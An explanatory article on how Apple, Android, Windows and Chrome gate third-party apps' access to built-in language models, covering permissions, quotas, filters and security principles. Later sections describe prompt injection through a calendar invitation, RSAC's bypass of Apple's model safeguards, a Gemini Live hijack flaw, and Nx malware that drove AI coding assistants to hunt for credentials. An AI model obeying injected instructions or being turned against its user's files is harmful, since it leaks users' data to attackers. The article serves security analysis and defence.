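# Operating system permissions for apps that use built-in AI models

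## What is a built-in language model, and what does a permission control?

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large amount of text to produce text in response to text, and many now accept images and sound too. A built-in language model comes with an operating system or web browser. Apple puts such models on its phones, tablets and computers. Google puts one on Android phones and another in its Chrome browser, and Microsoft puts one on the Windows PCs it sells as Copilot+. The platforms use these models for their own features, such as summarising a recording or flagging a likely scam message. Apps from other companies, called third-party apps, can also send requests to the platform's model instead of including their own or paying for one on a remote server. In Chrome, these apps are websites and browser extensions. A system model is a model that the platform supplies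 and runs for these uses, either on the device or on the platform's own servers.

A permission is a rule about what an app may access, enforced by the operating system or browser. Phones have long had permissions for the camera, the contact list and the user's location. A built-in language model fits this scheme awkwardly because it has many uses. It can translate a menu, summarise a medical letter or, if an app connects it to other software, send a message.

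A user records a meeting with a hypothetical note-taking app from a small developer. The app transcribes the recording, uses the system model to summarize the transcript, checks the user's calendar to see who attended and when the group meets next, and then offers to email the summary to the attendees. Many users would want all of these features, but together they require the user to trust the app in several quite different ways.

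### The path of a request

Google's *Gemini Nano* documentation describes how an Android app gets a summary. The app first calls an application programming interface (API), a set of functions through which one program asks another for a service. Google offers APIs for particular tasks, such as summarising, proofreading and describing an image, and a general one that accepts any prompt. The API passes the request to AICore, the Android system service that runs Google's small model, Gemini Nano. AICore checks the text against safety filters and applies the feature's settings, which may include a small set of extra weights that specialises the model for one task. The model then runs on the phone's own hardware, and AICore screens the result before passing it to the app.

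Using a built-in model looks simple for a developer. In the Windows example in Microsoft's *Get started with Phi Silica* (2025), the app checks that the model is ready, sends it a prompt asking for the molecular formula of glucose, along with a limit on violent content, and receives text in return. Apple lets an app open a session with either a model on the device or a larger one on Private Cloud Compute, Apple's system of servers for AI requests.

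AICore handles each request in isolation, keeps no record of the input or output afterwards, and has no direct connection to the internet. These measures protect against leaks from the model service, but they do not restrict the app. Once the app receives the summary, it can send it anywhere if it has network access. A promise that the model runs on the device therefore covers the model's processing, but not where the summary goes next. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975), a founding text of computer security, distinguished controlling the release of information from controlling its use after release, which it called "putting strings on information". It described systems that controlled use after release as rare and incomplete.

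### Why apps share one model

Platforms share a model among apps mainly because models are large. According to Google's *Model management in Chrome* (2025), Chrome tests the speed of the computer's graphics processor and then downloads a version of Gemini Nano with roughly 2 billion or 4 billion parameters, the learned numbers that make up a model. Thurrott's *Google Clarifies How Chrome's Built-In AI Features Use Local Storage* reported that the download can take up to 4 GB of storage. If ten apps each kept their own copy, they would need up to 40 GB. Even for one shared copy, a 2025 version of Google's *The Prompt API* listed 22 GB of free disk space as a requirement, and Chrome deleted the model if free space fell below 10 GB.

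Working memory is the tighter limit on a phone. A conventional language model needs all its parameters in active memory while it runs, as Apple explained when it introduced its third generation of models in 2026. That generation has two on-device models, one with 3 billion parameters and one with 20 billion. Even at half a byte per parameter, the larger model would fill 10 GB, yet MacStories' *The Third Generation of Apple's Foundation Models and AFM Core Advanced* reports that it runs on phones with 12 GB of memory. Apple makes this possible by keeping the model in flash storage and loading between 1 and 4 billion parameters at a time. Few app developers could do this engineering themselves, and two apps that each loaded their own model would compete for the same memory. *Apple Sharpens Its GenAI Profile*, an article on the 2025 version of Apple's developer framework, concluded that bundling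 a model with an app is impractical for many developers and that whichever model the platform favours will probably be widely used. If so, the conditions a platform sets on its model will affect many apps.

The other reason to share a model is that each update needs only one download, rather than one for every separate copy. These downloads are large. Chrome downloads a complete new model for each update, then switches to it while the browser is running. Android keeps both the old and new versions for up to three days so that it can return to the old one without downloading gigabytes again, according to Google's *About Android AICore*.

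Developers whose apps share a built-in model no longer control when it changes. In February 2026, Apple released a new on-device model with iOS 26.4 and told developers to test their prompts against it, because the model would change when users updated their systems. The new model was better at following instructions and calling other software. An app that already had permission to use the old model could use the more capable one after the update, without any change to the app or the permission.

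Saltzer and Schroeder advised designers to minimise any mechanism that all users share and depend on, because each one is a possible path for information to pass between users. Where there was a choice, they preferred a library that each user could replace or decline. A system model goes against that advice, with good reason given its size, so it matters that AICore isolates one app's request from the next.

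### Computation, data and action

An app that uses a system model may receive up to three things, and they deserve separate treatment.

The first is computation. A game that uses the model to invent a shopkeeper's lines gets processor time and the model's abilities, without needing any information about the user. The request may still matter to the platform, since it drains the battery and could produce harmful text, but it hardly affects the user's privacy.

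The note-taking app gives the model a recording of several people, and then entries from a calendar. Access to the model does not by itself give the app access to the calendar. The app must first obtain the entries, through whatever permission the platform requires, and then include them in the model input, which is the text, images or sound it supplies with a request.

A language model acts through tools. Apple's *Foundation Models* documentation describes a tool as something the model can call "to gather information at runtime or perform side effects". The developer writes a function, such as one that searches the calendar, and describes it to the model. When the model selects the function, it produces a structured request that includes details such as a date. The surrounding software runs the function and adds the result to the model's input, and the model then continues, perhaps by calling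 another tool. Android's developer kit can automate this loop over many steps. Apple's definition covers both looking something up and sending something out, although a mistaken email is much harder to correct than a mistaken calendar search.

A model with tools also makes choices, such as which days to search or which address to write to, and the app's code then acts on them with whatever access the app has. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) compares this to an operating system in which the model is an untrusted user. The model's tools correspond to system calls, the requests by which a program asks the operating system to do something privileged, and the software that runs the tools is responsible for checking each one. The paper is about AI agents with far wider powers than a note-taking app, some of which can run shell commands and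 install new skills from a marketplace. The comparison still holds for a note-taking app because there, too, the model chooses an action and the app's code carries it out.

Google's *Permissions on Android* separates restricted data, such as contacts, from restricted actions, such as recording audio. Computation by a general-purpose model is a new third category. A single permission to "use AI" would leave unclear whether the user had agreed to let the app access data, take actions, or run the model.

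### Sandboxes and the kinds of permission

Permissions only make sense if apps are isolated to begin with. On Apple's mobile systems, every third-party app runs in a sandbox. It has its own directory for files, cannot read other apps' files, and can reach anything else only through services that the system explicitly provides, according to Apple's *Security of runtime process in iOS, iPadOS, and visionOS*. Android gives each app package its own identifier, normally at installation, so that the system can tell apps' requests apart, according to AICP's *Android permissions for system developers*. Saltzer and Schroeder pictured protection as a wall around each object, with a guarded door in it. The kinds of permission differ mainly in whom the system consults about access, and when.

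The process often starts with a manifest declaration, a line in a file inside the app's package stating that the app will use a protected feature. (Windows calls this declaration a "capability".) For features that Google considers low-risk, the declaration is enough, and Android grants the permission automatically when the user installs the app. The store lists these install-time permissions on the app's page. Internet access is one of them, so an app that has a meeting summary can usually send it off the phone. Android grants a stricter kind, the signature permission, only to apps that carry the same signing certificate as the app or system that defined the permission.

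Apps request run-time permissions from the user while they are running. Android reserves these permissions for access that can do more harm, such as access to the microphone, contacts or location, and calls them "dangerous" permissions. Up to Android 5.1, users granted even these when they installed or updated an app. From version 6.0, apps had to ask while in use, a change that the Android Open Source Project says was meant to make permissions more understandable, useful and secure. Google advises developers to wait until the user starts an action that needs the permission. For example, a messaging app would ask for the microphone only after the user presses the button to send an audio message.

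Android uses special access for some especially powerful actions, such as drawing over other apps. Users turn it on or off with a switch in the system settings. Only the platform and device makers can define these permissions.

An entitlement works differently, because the platform's owner makes the main decision. Apple's *Entitlements* defines it as a right or privilege that grants an app particular capabilities. The app carries it inside its code signature, so nobody can alter it after signing. Developers can switch on some entitlements themselves but must apply to Apple for others. The user may never hear of them, but an app that controls a home's lights and locks needs both an entitlement and the user's explicit consent. Apple's list now includes an entitlement for using Private Cloud Compute and another for running a model on the device's AI processor in the background, both of which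 control access to computation regardless of what data the app sends.

A gate, in this broad sense, is any condition an app must meet before it can use the system model, including passing the store's own checks, known as app review.

### Least privilege, the confused deputy and contextual integrity

Three older ideas help in judging whether a gate is good. Least privilege is the principle that a program should run with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job", in the words of Saltzer and Schroeder. In their example, an airline reservation agent can book and cancel seats for passengers whose names the agent can supply, but only the boarding agent can print the full passenger list. The principle limits the damage from an accident and reduces the number of programs to examine after a misuse. An app is over-privileged if it has access its functions do not need, as the note-taking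 app would be if it only summarised recordings but could also read the calendar.

A confused deputy is a program with wide access that is led to use it on behalf of someone who lacks that access. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) tells the story behind the name. At Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers, a compiler (a program that turns source code into something a machine can run) kept usage statistics in a system directory, so the company gave it the right to write to files there. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output, and one of them named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system checked the compiler's rights, which covered that file, and let it write over the billing records.

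Hardy concluded that the compiler "serves two masters" and could not keep their authority separate. The code was correct until the company added the extra right. Tymshare tried a patch that let a program specify which of its two authorities it was using, but some programs soon needed more than two. Hardy preferred to replace the general right with a separate unforgeable token for each file, which identified the file and authorised the program to write to it. Computer scientists call such a token a capability, a meaning unrelated to the everyday sense of something a model is able to do.

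A language model with tools is in much the same position as the compiler. It processes the developer's instructions and the user's material as one run of text, and Pirch and colleagues observed that all four agents they examined mixed trusted and untrusted data in this way. If a calendar invitation contains a sentence telling its reader to forward the meeting notes to an outside address, the model may follow that instruction. This failure is known as prompt injection. It lets the invitation's author, who has no right to send email from the user's account, use the app's permission to do so. Least privilege gives only partial protection here, since an app that looks up meetings and emails summaries needs access to both the calendar and email.

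Contextual integrity comes from the philosophy of privacy. Nissenbaum (2004) argued in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* that a flow of information is proper when it fits the norms of the setting it came from. Some norms concern what people may appropriately reveal. In an example from Zimmer (2005), *Privacy as Contextual Integrity (Part 2)*, a patient tells a doctor about a physical condition but not about salary. Other norms concern where the information may go afterwards. Many people would not mind if their doctor gave their records to another doctor but would object if the doctor sold them to a marketing company (Bit by Bit, *6.6.3 Privacy*). The records are the same either way, so a rule that sorts information into public and private cannot distinguish between these cases.

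For the note-taking app, this idea covers people the other two leave out: the other participants in the meeting. Everyone there was speaking to the others in the room. Sending them a summary probably fits what they expected, but sending one to an advertiser does not, even if the user tapped "Allow" for the microphone and the app needed the recording. Applying the idea is difficult because someone has to know the norms. Those between a doctor and a patient are old and fairly settled, but colleagues in a recorded meeting may never have discussed whether a model should process what they said.

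## What do Apple, Android, Windows and Chrome require of an app today?

All four platforms let third-party apps send text to the system model. Most of their conditions concern how and when apps may do so, and very few concern the text itself. The platforms otherwise have little in common. Apple restricts its server model to small developers, Android limits when and how much apps can use the model, Windows gives the user a switch for each app, and Chrome checks the web page that makes the request.

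The rules also change quickly, so older descriptions are unreliable. In April 2026 Microsoft began enforcing a rule that apps needed its explicit approval to use the Windows language model. Microsoft dropped the rule in October, but it still appears in some of the company's documentation.

### Apple

Apple requires little of apps that use its on-device model. Developers reach the model through the Foundation Models framework, a library for sending requests and receiving answers. In a video for developers, Apple (2026) showed that an app needs only three lines of code: one to load the framework, one to open a session and one to send the prompt. There is no limit on the number of requests. The app does not appear to need an entitlement either, since the only one Apple lists under Foundation Models is for Private Cloud Compute.

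A user can turn off Apple's built-in model, but only by opting out of Apple Intelligence (Apple's name for its built-in AI features), which affects every app that relies on the model. Someone who distrusts only the note-taking app would do better to deny it the microphone. On Apple's developer forum, a_okano asked in *Recommended App Store distribution strategy for apps that require Foundation Models* how to stop people from downloading an app that would not work on their devices. An Apple engineer replied that the App Store has no filter for this, and that the model can be unavailable even on a compatible device if the user has opted out, lives in an unsupported region, or has chosen an unsupported language for Siri. The engineer advised developers to offer some basic functions to everyone.

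Private Cloud Compute has much stricter conditions, which depend on the developer's size. According to Apple's *Accessing Private Cloud Compute*, the developer must belong to the App Store Small Business Program, and none of the developer's apps may have reached 2 million first-time downloads. The developer must also apply for the entitlement, which Apple assigns to the developer's account. If a developer later outgrows the conditions, Apple notifies them, and they have six months to move to another model.

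These conditions do not depend on what the app does. A diary app with 50,000 downloads could qualify to send diary entries to the server model, while a crossword app with 3 million downloads could not send it crossword clues. Apple presents the scheme as a way to make a large model accessible to small developers, who pay nothing to use it. The cut-off probably also limits Apple's costs, but it may be unfair to larger developers.

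Apple sets a daily limit on the requests each user's iCloud account can send to the server, and people who pay for iCloud+ get a higher limit. An app that sends many requests therefore presumably leaves fewer for the user's other apps. An app can check whether the user is close to the limit and show a button that offers ways to raise it. Apple advises developers to put the message about the limit in a label that stays beside the relevant control, because an alert disappears once the user dismisses it.

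A developer can move a feature from the device to the server by changing one line of code, and the app's tools work as before. For the note-taking app, that line determines whether a transcript stays on the phone or goes to Apple's servers. Apple says that the servers use the data only for the request and never store it, and that independent researchers have verified this.

### Android

Android lets an app use the model only while it is the top app in the foreground, according to Google's *Overview of the ML Kit GenAI APIs*. Even a foreground service, a task that can keep running with a visible notification after the user switches to another app, cannot use the model. If someone stops a recording and opens their email, the note-taking app cannot start summarizing the recording until they return to it. If the app tries earlier, AICore returns an error.

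Requiring an app to be in the foreground prevents some quiet misuse, such as working through a person's messages overnight, but it is weaker evidence of what the user wants. While someone scrolls through a recipe, for example, the recipe app is in the foreground and could send the model any data it has.

AICore also limits how much each app can use the model. An app that makes too many requests in a short time gets a "busy" error, and Google advises the developer to retry at increasing intervals. Exceeding a longer-term quota, such as a daily one, returns a separate error code whose name refers to battery use. The overview gives no figures for either quota, so developers have to find the limits by testing. Because the quotas are separate for each app, heavy use by one app does not reduce another's quota, whereas it might on Private Cloud Compute.

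What an Android app can do with the built-in model also depends on the phone. Google supports its task-specific APIs and its general one, the Prompt API, on different sets of devices. Samsung's Galaxy S25, for example, supports summarising, proofreading, rewriting and describing images but not the Prompt API, so an app on that phone can ask for a summary but cannot write its own instructions to the model. Google presents this as a matter of device support, but it restricts the app just as a permission limited to certain tasks would.

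Google requires developers to accept additional terms of service and makes them solely responsible for the safety of their app and its user experience. It does not require them to ask the user for permission.

AICore isolates each request and keeps no record of it. It is also closed to most other software packages on the phone. Google makes exceptions for certain system packages, and the list of exceptions can change only with a full update of the operating system. To get anything from the internet, such as a new model, AICore must go through a separate app, Private Compute Services, whose source code is public.

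### Windows

An app must have package identity so that Windows can tell which app is requesting access to the model. This is an identifier that an app normally gets when Windows installs it as a package. Microsoft introduced this requirement with Windows updates in May and June 2025. The developer must also add a declaration to the app's manifest, named systemAIModels in Microsoft's guide to getting started. An app that lacks either the identity or the declaration is likely to get an access error, according to Microsoft's *Windows AI API troubleshooting*.

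Every app makes the same declaration, whether it will summarise documents or hold an open-ended conversation, and whatever data it will use. The declaration is useful because it ties the app to a setting the user can change. Geek Rewind's *How to enable or disable text and image generation for apps* shows that Windows stores the user's choice under the same name as the declaration, systemAIModels.

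#### The approval that Microsoft dropped

Until recently the developer also needed Microsoft's permission. Microsoft had made the language model a Limited Access Feature, a part of Windows that an app can use only with an unlock code (which Microsoft calls a token). Developers requested the code from Microsoft through a form, and the app presented it when it ran. Microsoft's *LimitedAccessFeatures Class* says a feature may be restricted this way because it isn't ready for wide use, or because it has legitimate uses but malicious apps could abuse it.

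The check was part of the Windows App SDK, the development kit through which apps reach the model. Microsoft's *Windows App SDK 2.0 release notes* (2026) record that enforcement began in a preview version on 31 March 2026 and in the stable version on 29 April. Microsoft removed the requirement in the version released on 27 October. Apps that use earlier versions must still meet it, so a developer can avoid it by updating the kit.

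The notes give no reason for the change, so it is hard to tell whether Microsoft had stopped worrying about abuse or had only been waiting for the feature to mature. A new app no longer needs Microsoft's approval before it can call the model. The remaining controls are the declaration, the content filters and the user's settings.

#### Content filters

Windows checks both the prompt and the response for four categories of harmful content: hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. The developer can adjust the filter for each category and set different levels for prompts and responses. The default is medium. Windows blocks the most severe content at every setting.

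Microsoft warns that the filters may occasionally block text that merely resembles a sensitive topic. This could happen often in an app that summarises counselling sessions, and its developer would need to test several filter levels. The user cannot choose the level because it is set in the app's code.

#### The settings page

Windows users can control apps' access to the built-in models on a settings page called "Text and image generation". The page first appeared in preview versions of Windows in July 2025. The software site MajorGeeks describes switches for the whole PC, the current user's account and individual apps. The page also lists the apps that asked to use the models in the last seven days, according to Brink's *See Text and Image Generation Recent Activity by Apps in Windows 11*. In an organisation, an administrator can override the user's choice through Group Policy, a Windows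 tool for applying settings centrally. The user's switch then turns grey, according to The Windows Club's *Enable or disable text and image generation for apps*.

In Windows, apps' access to the built-in model is on by default. Windows Latest's *Windows 11's Text and image generation privacy page* (2026) notes that Windows asks the user when an app first tries to use the microphone, but not when it first calls the model. The privacy page lists recent activity at the bottom, in a section the user has to expand, so it is most useful to people who already suspect something. Many people who have seen the page have misread it.

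The list shows how many requests an app has made for each kind of generation. A user might notice that the note-taking app had made 400 requests in a week with only two meetings, which would be odd. The user could not tell from the number which recordings the app had used.

An app that checks for the model can receive the code DisabledByUser when the user has turned access off. Until May 2026, some apps could also receive this code by mistake when Windows had not yet installed the necessary files. They might then have sent users to turn on a setting that was already on. Microsoft fixed the error in version 2.1.3 of the kit.

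Windows may also need to download the model. Microsoft tells developers to have their app first show a consent dialog with the download's size and network use. The dialog covers the download but not what the app will do with the model afterwards. On PCs that run the model on a graphics processor, the user can later delete it in the settings, according to Microsoft's *Phi Silica transparency note*. On Copilot+ PCs, Windows manages the model itself.

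All these rules concern calls to the model. In *Ignite 2025 furthering Windows as the premier platform for developers* (2025), Microsoft announced separate controls for AI agents and the connectors they use.

Microsoft also plans to replace Phi Silica with a smaller model, Aion Instruct (Al-Joundi, 2026, *Microsoft Aion Instruct*). Testers were to get it from late November 2026, with general release planned for late January. To meet legal requirements in some regions, Microsoft added an invisible watermark, a pattern in the model's output that identifies the text as AI-generated. Most developers will not have to do anything, and their apps will start using the new model when Windows does.

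### Chrome

Extensions have been able to use Chrome's Prompt API since Chrome 138, and websites since Chrome 148. A website doesn't have to be installed or listed in a store, so Chrome has to apply its conditions when the page calls the model. Two other browser makers oppose the API.

Mozilla's *Prompt API* lists the main conditions a page must meet to start a session with the model. The page must have arrived over HTTPS, an encrypted connection that makes it hard for someone on the same network to insert their own code. The user must also have interacted with the page recently, for example by clicking on it.

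The click can be for something unrelated, such as "next page", which shows that a person is there but is little evidence that they want the page to use a language model. The click is also required only to create a session. The page can then keep sending prompts to that session without another click.

Chrome has a separate rule for pages that contain material from several companies. According to Google, a news site can use the model by default, but an advertisement in a frame loaded from an advertiser's server cannot, unless the site grants the frame access with an attribute in the page's code. A site can also block the model through its Permissions-Policy header, a list of rules about browser features sent with the page. If the header's language-model rule forbids access, Chrome reports the model as unavailable and rejects attempts to use it.

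This rule protects a site from the companies whose content it embeds. It gives the user no control over the site itself, because the site's owner writes the policy.

Web workers, scripts that run in the background of a page, cannot use the Prompt API for now. Google says this is because Chrome would have to work out which page is responsible for each worker before it could check the permissions policy. Google asks developers of both extensions and websites to acknowledge its policy on prohibited uses of generative AI. But a website can go online without Google reviewing it, so compliance depends largely on the developer's good faith.

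The first use of the API can also start the model download. Chrome shows no prompt beforehand, according to the blogger Voss. Google's *Inform users of model download* (2025) shows developers how to display its progress, which leaves the site to tell the user what is happening.

### The four platforms compared

| Platform | Who decides | What the gates limit | What the user sees | How access ends |
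|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple, on the device | The user, for Apple Intelligence as a whole | Devices, regions and languages | The Apple Intelligence setting | The user opts out of Apple Intelligence |
| Apple, Private Cloud Compute | Apple, through an entitlement | The developer's size; each user's daily requests | The app's notice about the daily limit | The user reaches the limit, or the developer outgrows the conditions and has six months to leave |
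| Android | Google, through AICore | Background use; each app's requests and battery use | No prompt among Google's conditions | AICore refuses requests from the background or over the quota |
| Windows | The developer declares use; the user or an administrator can forbid it | Undeclared use; harmful content | A settings page with switches and seven days of activity | Someone turns off the app, the account or the whole PC |
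| Chrome | The website's owner, for the site and its embedded frames | Insecure pages, untouched pages and frames from other sites | Download progress, if the site shows it | The site's policy blocks the model |

Windows stands out for letting the user block one app from using the model without blocking the others. Apple's opt-out covers everything at once. In Chrome, closing the page stops the site from using the model until the user's next visit.

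Android's restrictions mainly protect the battery, as the name of the daily quota's error code suggests. The ban on background use serves the same purpose. Laptops have a similar problem. Microsoft warns in its transparency note that running the model on a graphics processor may drain the battery quickly and slow other programs. It leaves developers to manage this and advises them to monitor their apps' use of the processor.

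Apple restricts access to Private Cloud Compute to limit its own costs. It caps requests to these servers, which it pays for, but not requests to the on-device model, which runs on the user's hardware and electricity. Users can also buy a higher cap with iCloud+, which would make no sense if the cap were there to protect privacy.

The content filters on Windows and in AICore protect users from harmful text and protect the platforms from blame for it. Google's terms and prohibited-uses policy add rules that a filter could not easily apply. Watermarking helps other people recognise the model's text after it leaves the app.

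Some of the measures protect data, though mostly from the platform and other apps rather than from the app that made the request. AICore isolates requests from one another, Private Cloud Compute does not store them, and Microsoft promises in its transparency note that Phi Silica sends no prompts or outputs to Microsoft.

### Limits on what the app puts into the model

These rules barely limit the private data an app can put in a request. The older permissions still apply, so the note-taking app needs microphone access before it can record a meeting. Once it has the recording, none of the rules depend on whether the user or anyone else in the room expected it to go to a language model.

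The filters on Windows and in AICore examine the input, but they don't check for the content that matters for privacy. None of Microsoft's four categories covers personal information. A list of customers' bank details would probably pass, while a victim's account of an assault might be blocked.

Limits on length have a larger practical effect. These limits are in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and 1,000 tokens is roughly 750 English words. An hour-long meeting at 150 words a minute comes to 9,000 words, or about 12,000 tokens. Phi Silica accepts about 3,500 tokens, or about 17 minutes of speech. Apple's on-device model handles 4,096 tokens, or 8,192 on newer devices with version 27 of the operating system, and the limit includes the model's answer. Apple's server model handles 32,768 tokens.

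A developer who wants to summarise the whole meeting in one request therefore has a reason to send it to Apple's servers. The developer could instead split the transcript and summarise each part, but this takes more work and may miss connections between the parts. Because an app can always split its input, a length limit does not cap the total data it can process, though Android's quotas come closer to doing so.

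On Windows the problem will largely disappear, because Aion Instruct accepts 32,000 tokens. Al-Joundi presents this as an improvement, and it is one for the note-taking app, which will be able to process an hour's transcript on the device. Every app with access to the old model will also be able to submit about nine times as much text at once, without a new declaration or permission request.

In its transparency note, Microsoft tells developers to avoid prompting the model with sensitive personal information, such as health records or financial details, unless they have appropriate safeguards. It also tells them not to collect or log prompts and responses without the user's informed consent. This is the most direct guidance on model input in the platform documents discussed here, but Windows cannot enforce it. The content filter cannot detect whether the app has safeguards, and the manifest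 declaration has no place to describe them.

Blocking the system model can lead an app to send private data to a remote server. Apple, Google and Microsoft all suggest that developers prepare a substitute for when the model is unavailable, and that substitute may run in the cloud. Google offers a tool that switches to its cloud models automatically if the phone does not support Gemini Nano. In its getting-started guide, Microsoft suggests a cloud service as one option when a PC cannot run the model, including when a policy blocks it. If an administrator turns off the Windows model to keep documents under control, an app might therefore send them to another company. The transparency note recommends asking for the user's consent before falling back to the cloud, but the Windows switch controls only the models that Windows provides, so it would not stop an app from using a cloud model without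 asking.

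## What could an app do with the system's model that it could not do without it?

An app that cannot use the system model can usually use another one. Its developer can include a small model in the app or pay to send requests to a large model on a remote server. The second option is getting easier. *iOS 27 security* (2026), a review by the mobile app testing company NowSecure, notes that Anthropic and Google are publishing software packages that connect Apple developers directly to their server models, Claude and Gemini.

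Denying the note-taking app access to Apple's on-device model might therefore only move the transcript to another company's servers. *Writing Assistance APIs*, a draft specification for browser functions that summarise and rewrite text, makes a similar argument. The draft comes from a community group of the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which develops web standards. Websites can already send any data they hold to a cloud service, so according to the draft, a browser that runs these functions on its own servers adds no significant privacy risk.

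This is a good argument against treating the system model as dangerous in itself, but it is weaker when the alternatives are less useful to someone who wants to misuse a model. A remote model usually costs money, creates network traffic that others may notice, and depends on a provider that can close the account. A bundled model makes the app much larger. The on-device system model costs the developer nothing per request, may already be installed, and works offline. Apps also share it, which creates a few risks that separate models would not.

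### Battery, servers and harmful content

A website can save money by running its processing on visitors' computers. Cáceres (2025) raised this concern about Chrome's Prompt API on behalf of the W3C's Technical Architecture Group, which reviews proposed web features. The group thought that a hobby site with no revenue could reasonably ask visitors to supply computing power, but that a wealthy site that already makes money from showing them advertisements should not. It could not agree on an overall verdict on the API.

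Cáceres acknowledged that websites can already shift costs in this way with ordinary web code, so on the device the system model mostly makes an existing abuse more convenient. But sharing the model adds a risk that one app will interfere with another. The W3C draft says a background tab should not be able to block the foreground tab by calling the model constantly. It leaves the remedy to browser makers but suggests queues and rate limits, which are similar to Android's existing quotas.

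Only an app that uses the system's model could run up costs on the platform's paid servers. The user could also lose money. The Prompt API's design allows a browser to send prompts to a cloud model, perhaps one the user subscribes to. Cáceres warned that a site could then use up the user's paid quota, and argued that the user should decide how much each site may spend. An app needs only access to computation, not personal data, to cause any of these harms.

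Generating harmful content also requires only computation, but here the system model adds little. A developer who wants abusive text can avoid the platform's filters by downloading an open-weight model, which anyone can copy and run. Splunk's *PromptLock PoC Ransomware* describes experimental ransomware, software that locks a victim's files and demands payment, from an academic study. The security company ESET found the ransomware in August 2025. It used an open-weight model running locally, so restricting access to the system model would not have stopped it. Filters are more useful for the many developers who don't want to produce harmful text but might do so by accident.

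### Identifying a device

Websites can recognise a visitor by combining small differences between devices, a practice called fingerprinting. A system model gives websites more differences to measure. A model supplied by the website would not add this risk, because it would be the same for every visitor.

The W3C draft measures the risk in bits, each of which can halve the group a visitor might belong to. A browser can report that a model is unavailable, downloadable, downloading or available, which provides two bits. If a browser downloaded a separate addition to the model for each type, format and length of summary, their download status would provide about 6.6 bits, enough to sort visitors into nearly a hundred groups. The status can also be sensitive in itself, since someone who has downloaded a translator for a minority language may belong to that minority. The draft therefore allows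 browsers to fake a download when the translator is already installed.

A site can send test prompts and compare the answers with those of known versions to work out which version of the model a browser uses, even if the browser follows the draft and does not reveal it. The best defence is to tie each browser version to one model version, so that a site learns nothing new from identifying the model. A browser that uses the operating system's model may be unable to do this because it does not control the model's updates.

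DataDome's *How Chrome's New AI Web APIs Are Enabling Hardware Fingerprinting* describes what a site might learn about a visitor's hardware from Chrome's built-in model. DataDome, which sells bot-detection software, found that only 4% of the traffic it observed could run Chrome's summarising function. Another 50% had inadequate hardware, and the result for the remaining 46% was unclear, presumably because many of those browsers lacked the function. A site that finds the function available has therefore narrowed the visitor down to about 4% of traffic. It can then time the model's responses to estimate how powerful the hardware is, though DataDome calls this method highly experimental. DataDome wants to use the results to catch bots that pose as ordinary laptops, but a company that tracks people could make the same measurements.

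Permissions for personal data would not help, because the site needs no personal data to check for the model or send it a harmless prompt. Cáceres suggested hiding the download from websites and having the browser ask the user about it, showing the model's size and the remaining disk space. Hiding the download would remove one clue, but a site could still time the model's answers.

A shared model could also leak information between apps if it learned from their requests. The W3C draft forbids browsers from training models on user input or storing that input where a model could access it later. Otherwise, one site might extract what the user had typed on another.

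### Inference from data the app already has

A user who lets the note-taking app read the calendar expects it to look up who attended a meeting. The same calendar might also show weekly hospital appointments, or three interviews with a rival employer in a month. A language model can search thousands of entries for such patterns without the developer writing a rule for each one.

Access to the data causes this risk, since an app with calendar and internet access could always have uploaded the calendar and analysed it elsewhere. The system model makes the analysis cheaper and lets the app do it on the phone. The app then has to send out only its conclusion, and a phrase such as "probably changing jobs" is much harder to spot in network traffic than a whole calendar.

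Small models are still limited at this kind of work. In *Living off the Local Model*, Fleshman and Lucas (2026) tested Chrome's built-in model on real emails. It was good at detecting whether a message contained personal data but considerably worse at identifying the type of data. Inferring facts that aren't stated in any message is probably even harder.

Someone other than the developer may be drawing the conclusions. Many free apps include code from advertising and analytics companies, and *Evolution of Android's Permission-based Security Model and Challenges* (2026) points out that this code has the same permissions as the app around it. An advertising library in the note-taking app could therefore read the calendar too, and could probably send its contents to the system model. A permission granted to the whole app would cover the library's requests as well as the developer's.

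### Prompt injection and access to other apps' data

The model behind Chrome's Prompt API has no access to the user's local data, as Chrome's built-in AI team stressed in the W3C's public review of the API. Developers write the prompts, and outsiders have no direct way to add to them, so the team argued that prompt injection was not a concern for the API. But a developer who wants to summarise an email has to put the email in the prompt, along with any instructions hidden in it.

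RSAC, the company behind a large annual security conference, attacked Apple's on-device model in this way. RSAC's *Is That a Bad Apple in Your Pocket?* reports that the attack got past Apple's safeguards in 76% of 100 tests. RSAC roughly estimated from the number of app reviews that 100,000 to 1 million people were already using vulnerable apps. Apple strengthened its defences in iOS and macOS 26.4, and RSAC had seen no sign of criminals using the attack.

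According to RSAC, an attacker might have reached any data available to the affected app, such as the health records in a fitness app. In the example it published, the model only insults the user. The harm depends on the data and actions that the app connects to the model, so an attacker can do much more through an app that lets the model search health records or send messages than through one that only displays the model's answer.

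An app with its own model would have the same weakness, so the system model mainly changes how many apps are affected at once. An attack that works on Apple's model may work on every app that uses it, but Apple can also protect them all with one update. If fifty developers each supplied their own model, an attacker might have to adapt the attack to each one, and some developers would probably never fix theirs. It is unclear which arrangement is safer overall.

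The case against gating fails when the platform's AI can reach things that the app cannot. Gemini Live, an assistant in a side panel of Chrome, has privileged access to the browser, including cameras, microphones and files. ITPro's *Flaw in Chrome's Gemini Live gave attackers access to user cameras* reports that researchers at Unit 42, part of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found a serious flaw that let a malicious extension with only basic permissions take over the assistant and use that access.

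The extension could not have gained this access by bringing its own model. Like the compiler in Hardy's story, the assistant had wide access for its own work, and the flaw let someone else use that access. Restricting access to Chrome's Prompt API would not have helped, because the extension did not need to use that API. Google needed a stronger barrier between extensions and the assistant.

### Malicious software that uses AI already on the machine

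Criminals have already used AI tools found on victims' computers. In August 2025, attackers released altered versions of Nx, a tool for building software. Snyk's *Weaponizing AI coding agents for malware in the Nx malicious package* describes how these versions tried to use coding assistants from Anthropic, Google and Amazon to search for sensitive files. The attackers wanted login keys and cryptocurrency wallets, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Npm Package Hijacked to Steal Data and Crypto via AI-Powered Malware*. Nx had 4.6 million downloads a week, and Socket's *Nx npm Packages Compromised in Supply Chain Attack Weaponizing AI CLI Tools* cites public data showing more than 1,000 victim accounts.

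Wiz's *The emerging use of malware invoking AI* discusses this attack and another that compromised an extension for the coding assistant Amazon Q. It suggests that attackers may use these tools because security software does not recognise the resulting behaviour, or because the victim's computer already trusts the tools.

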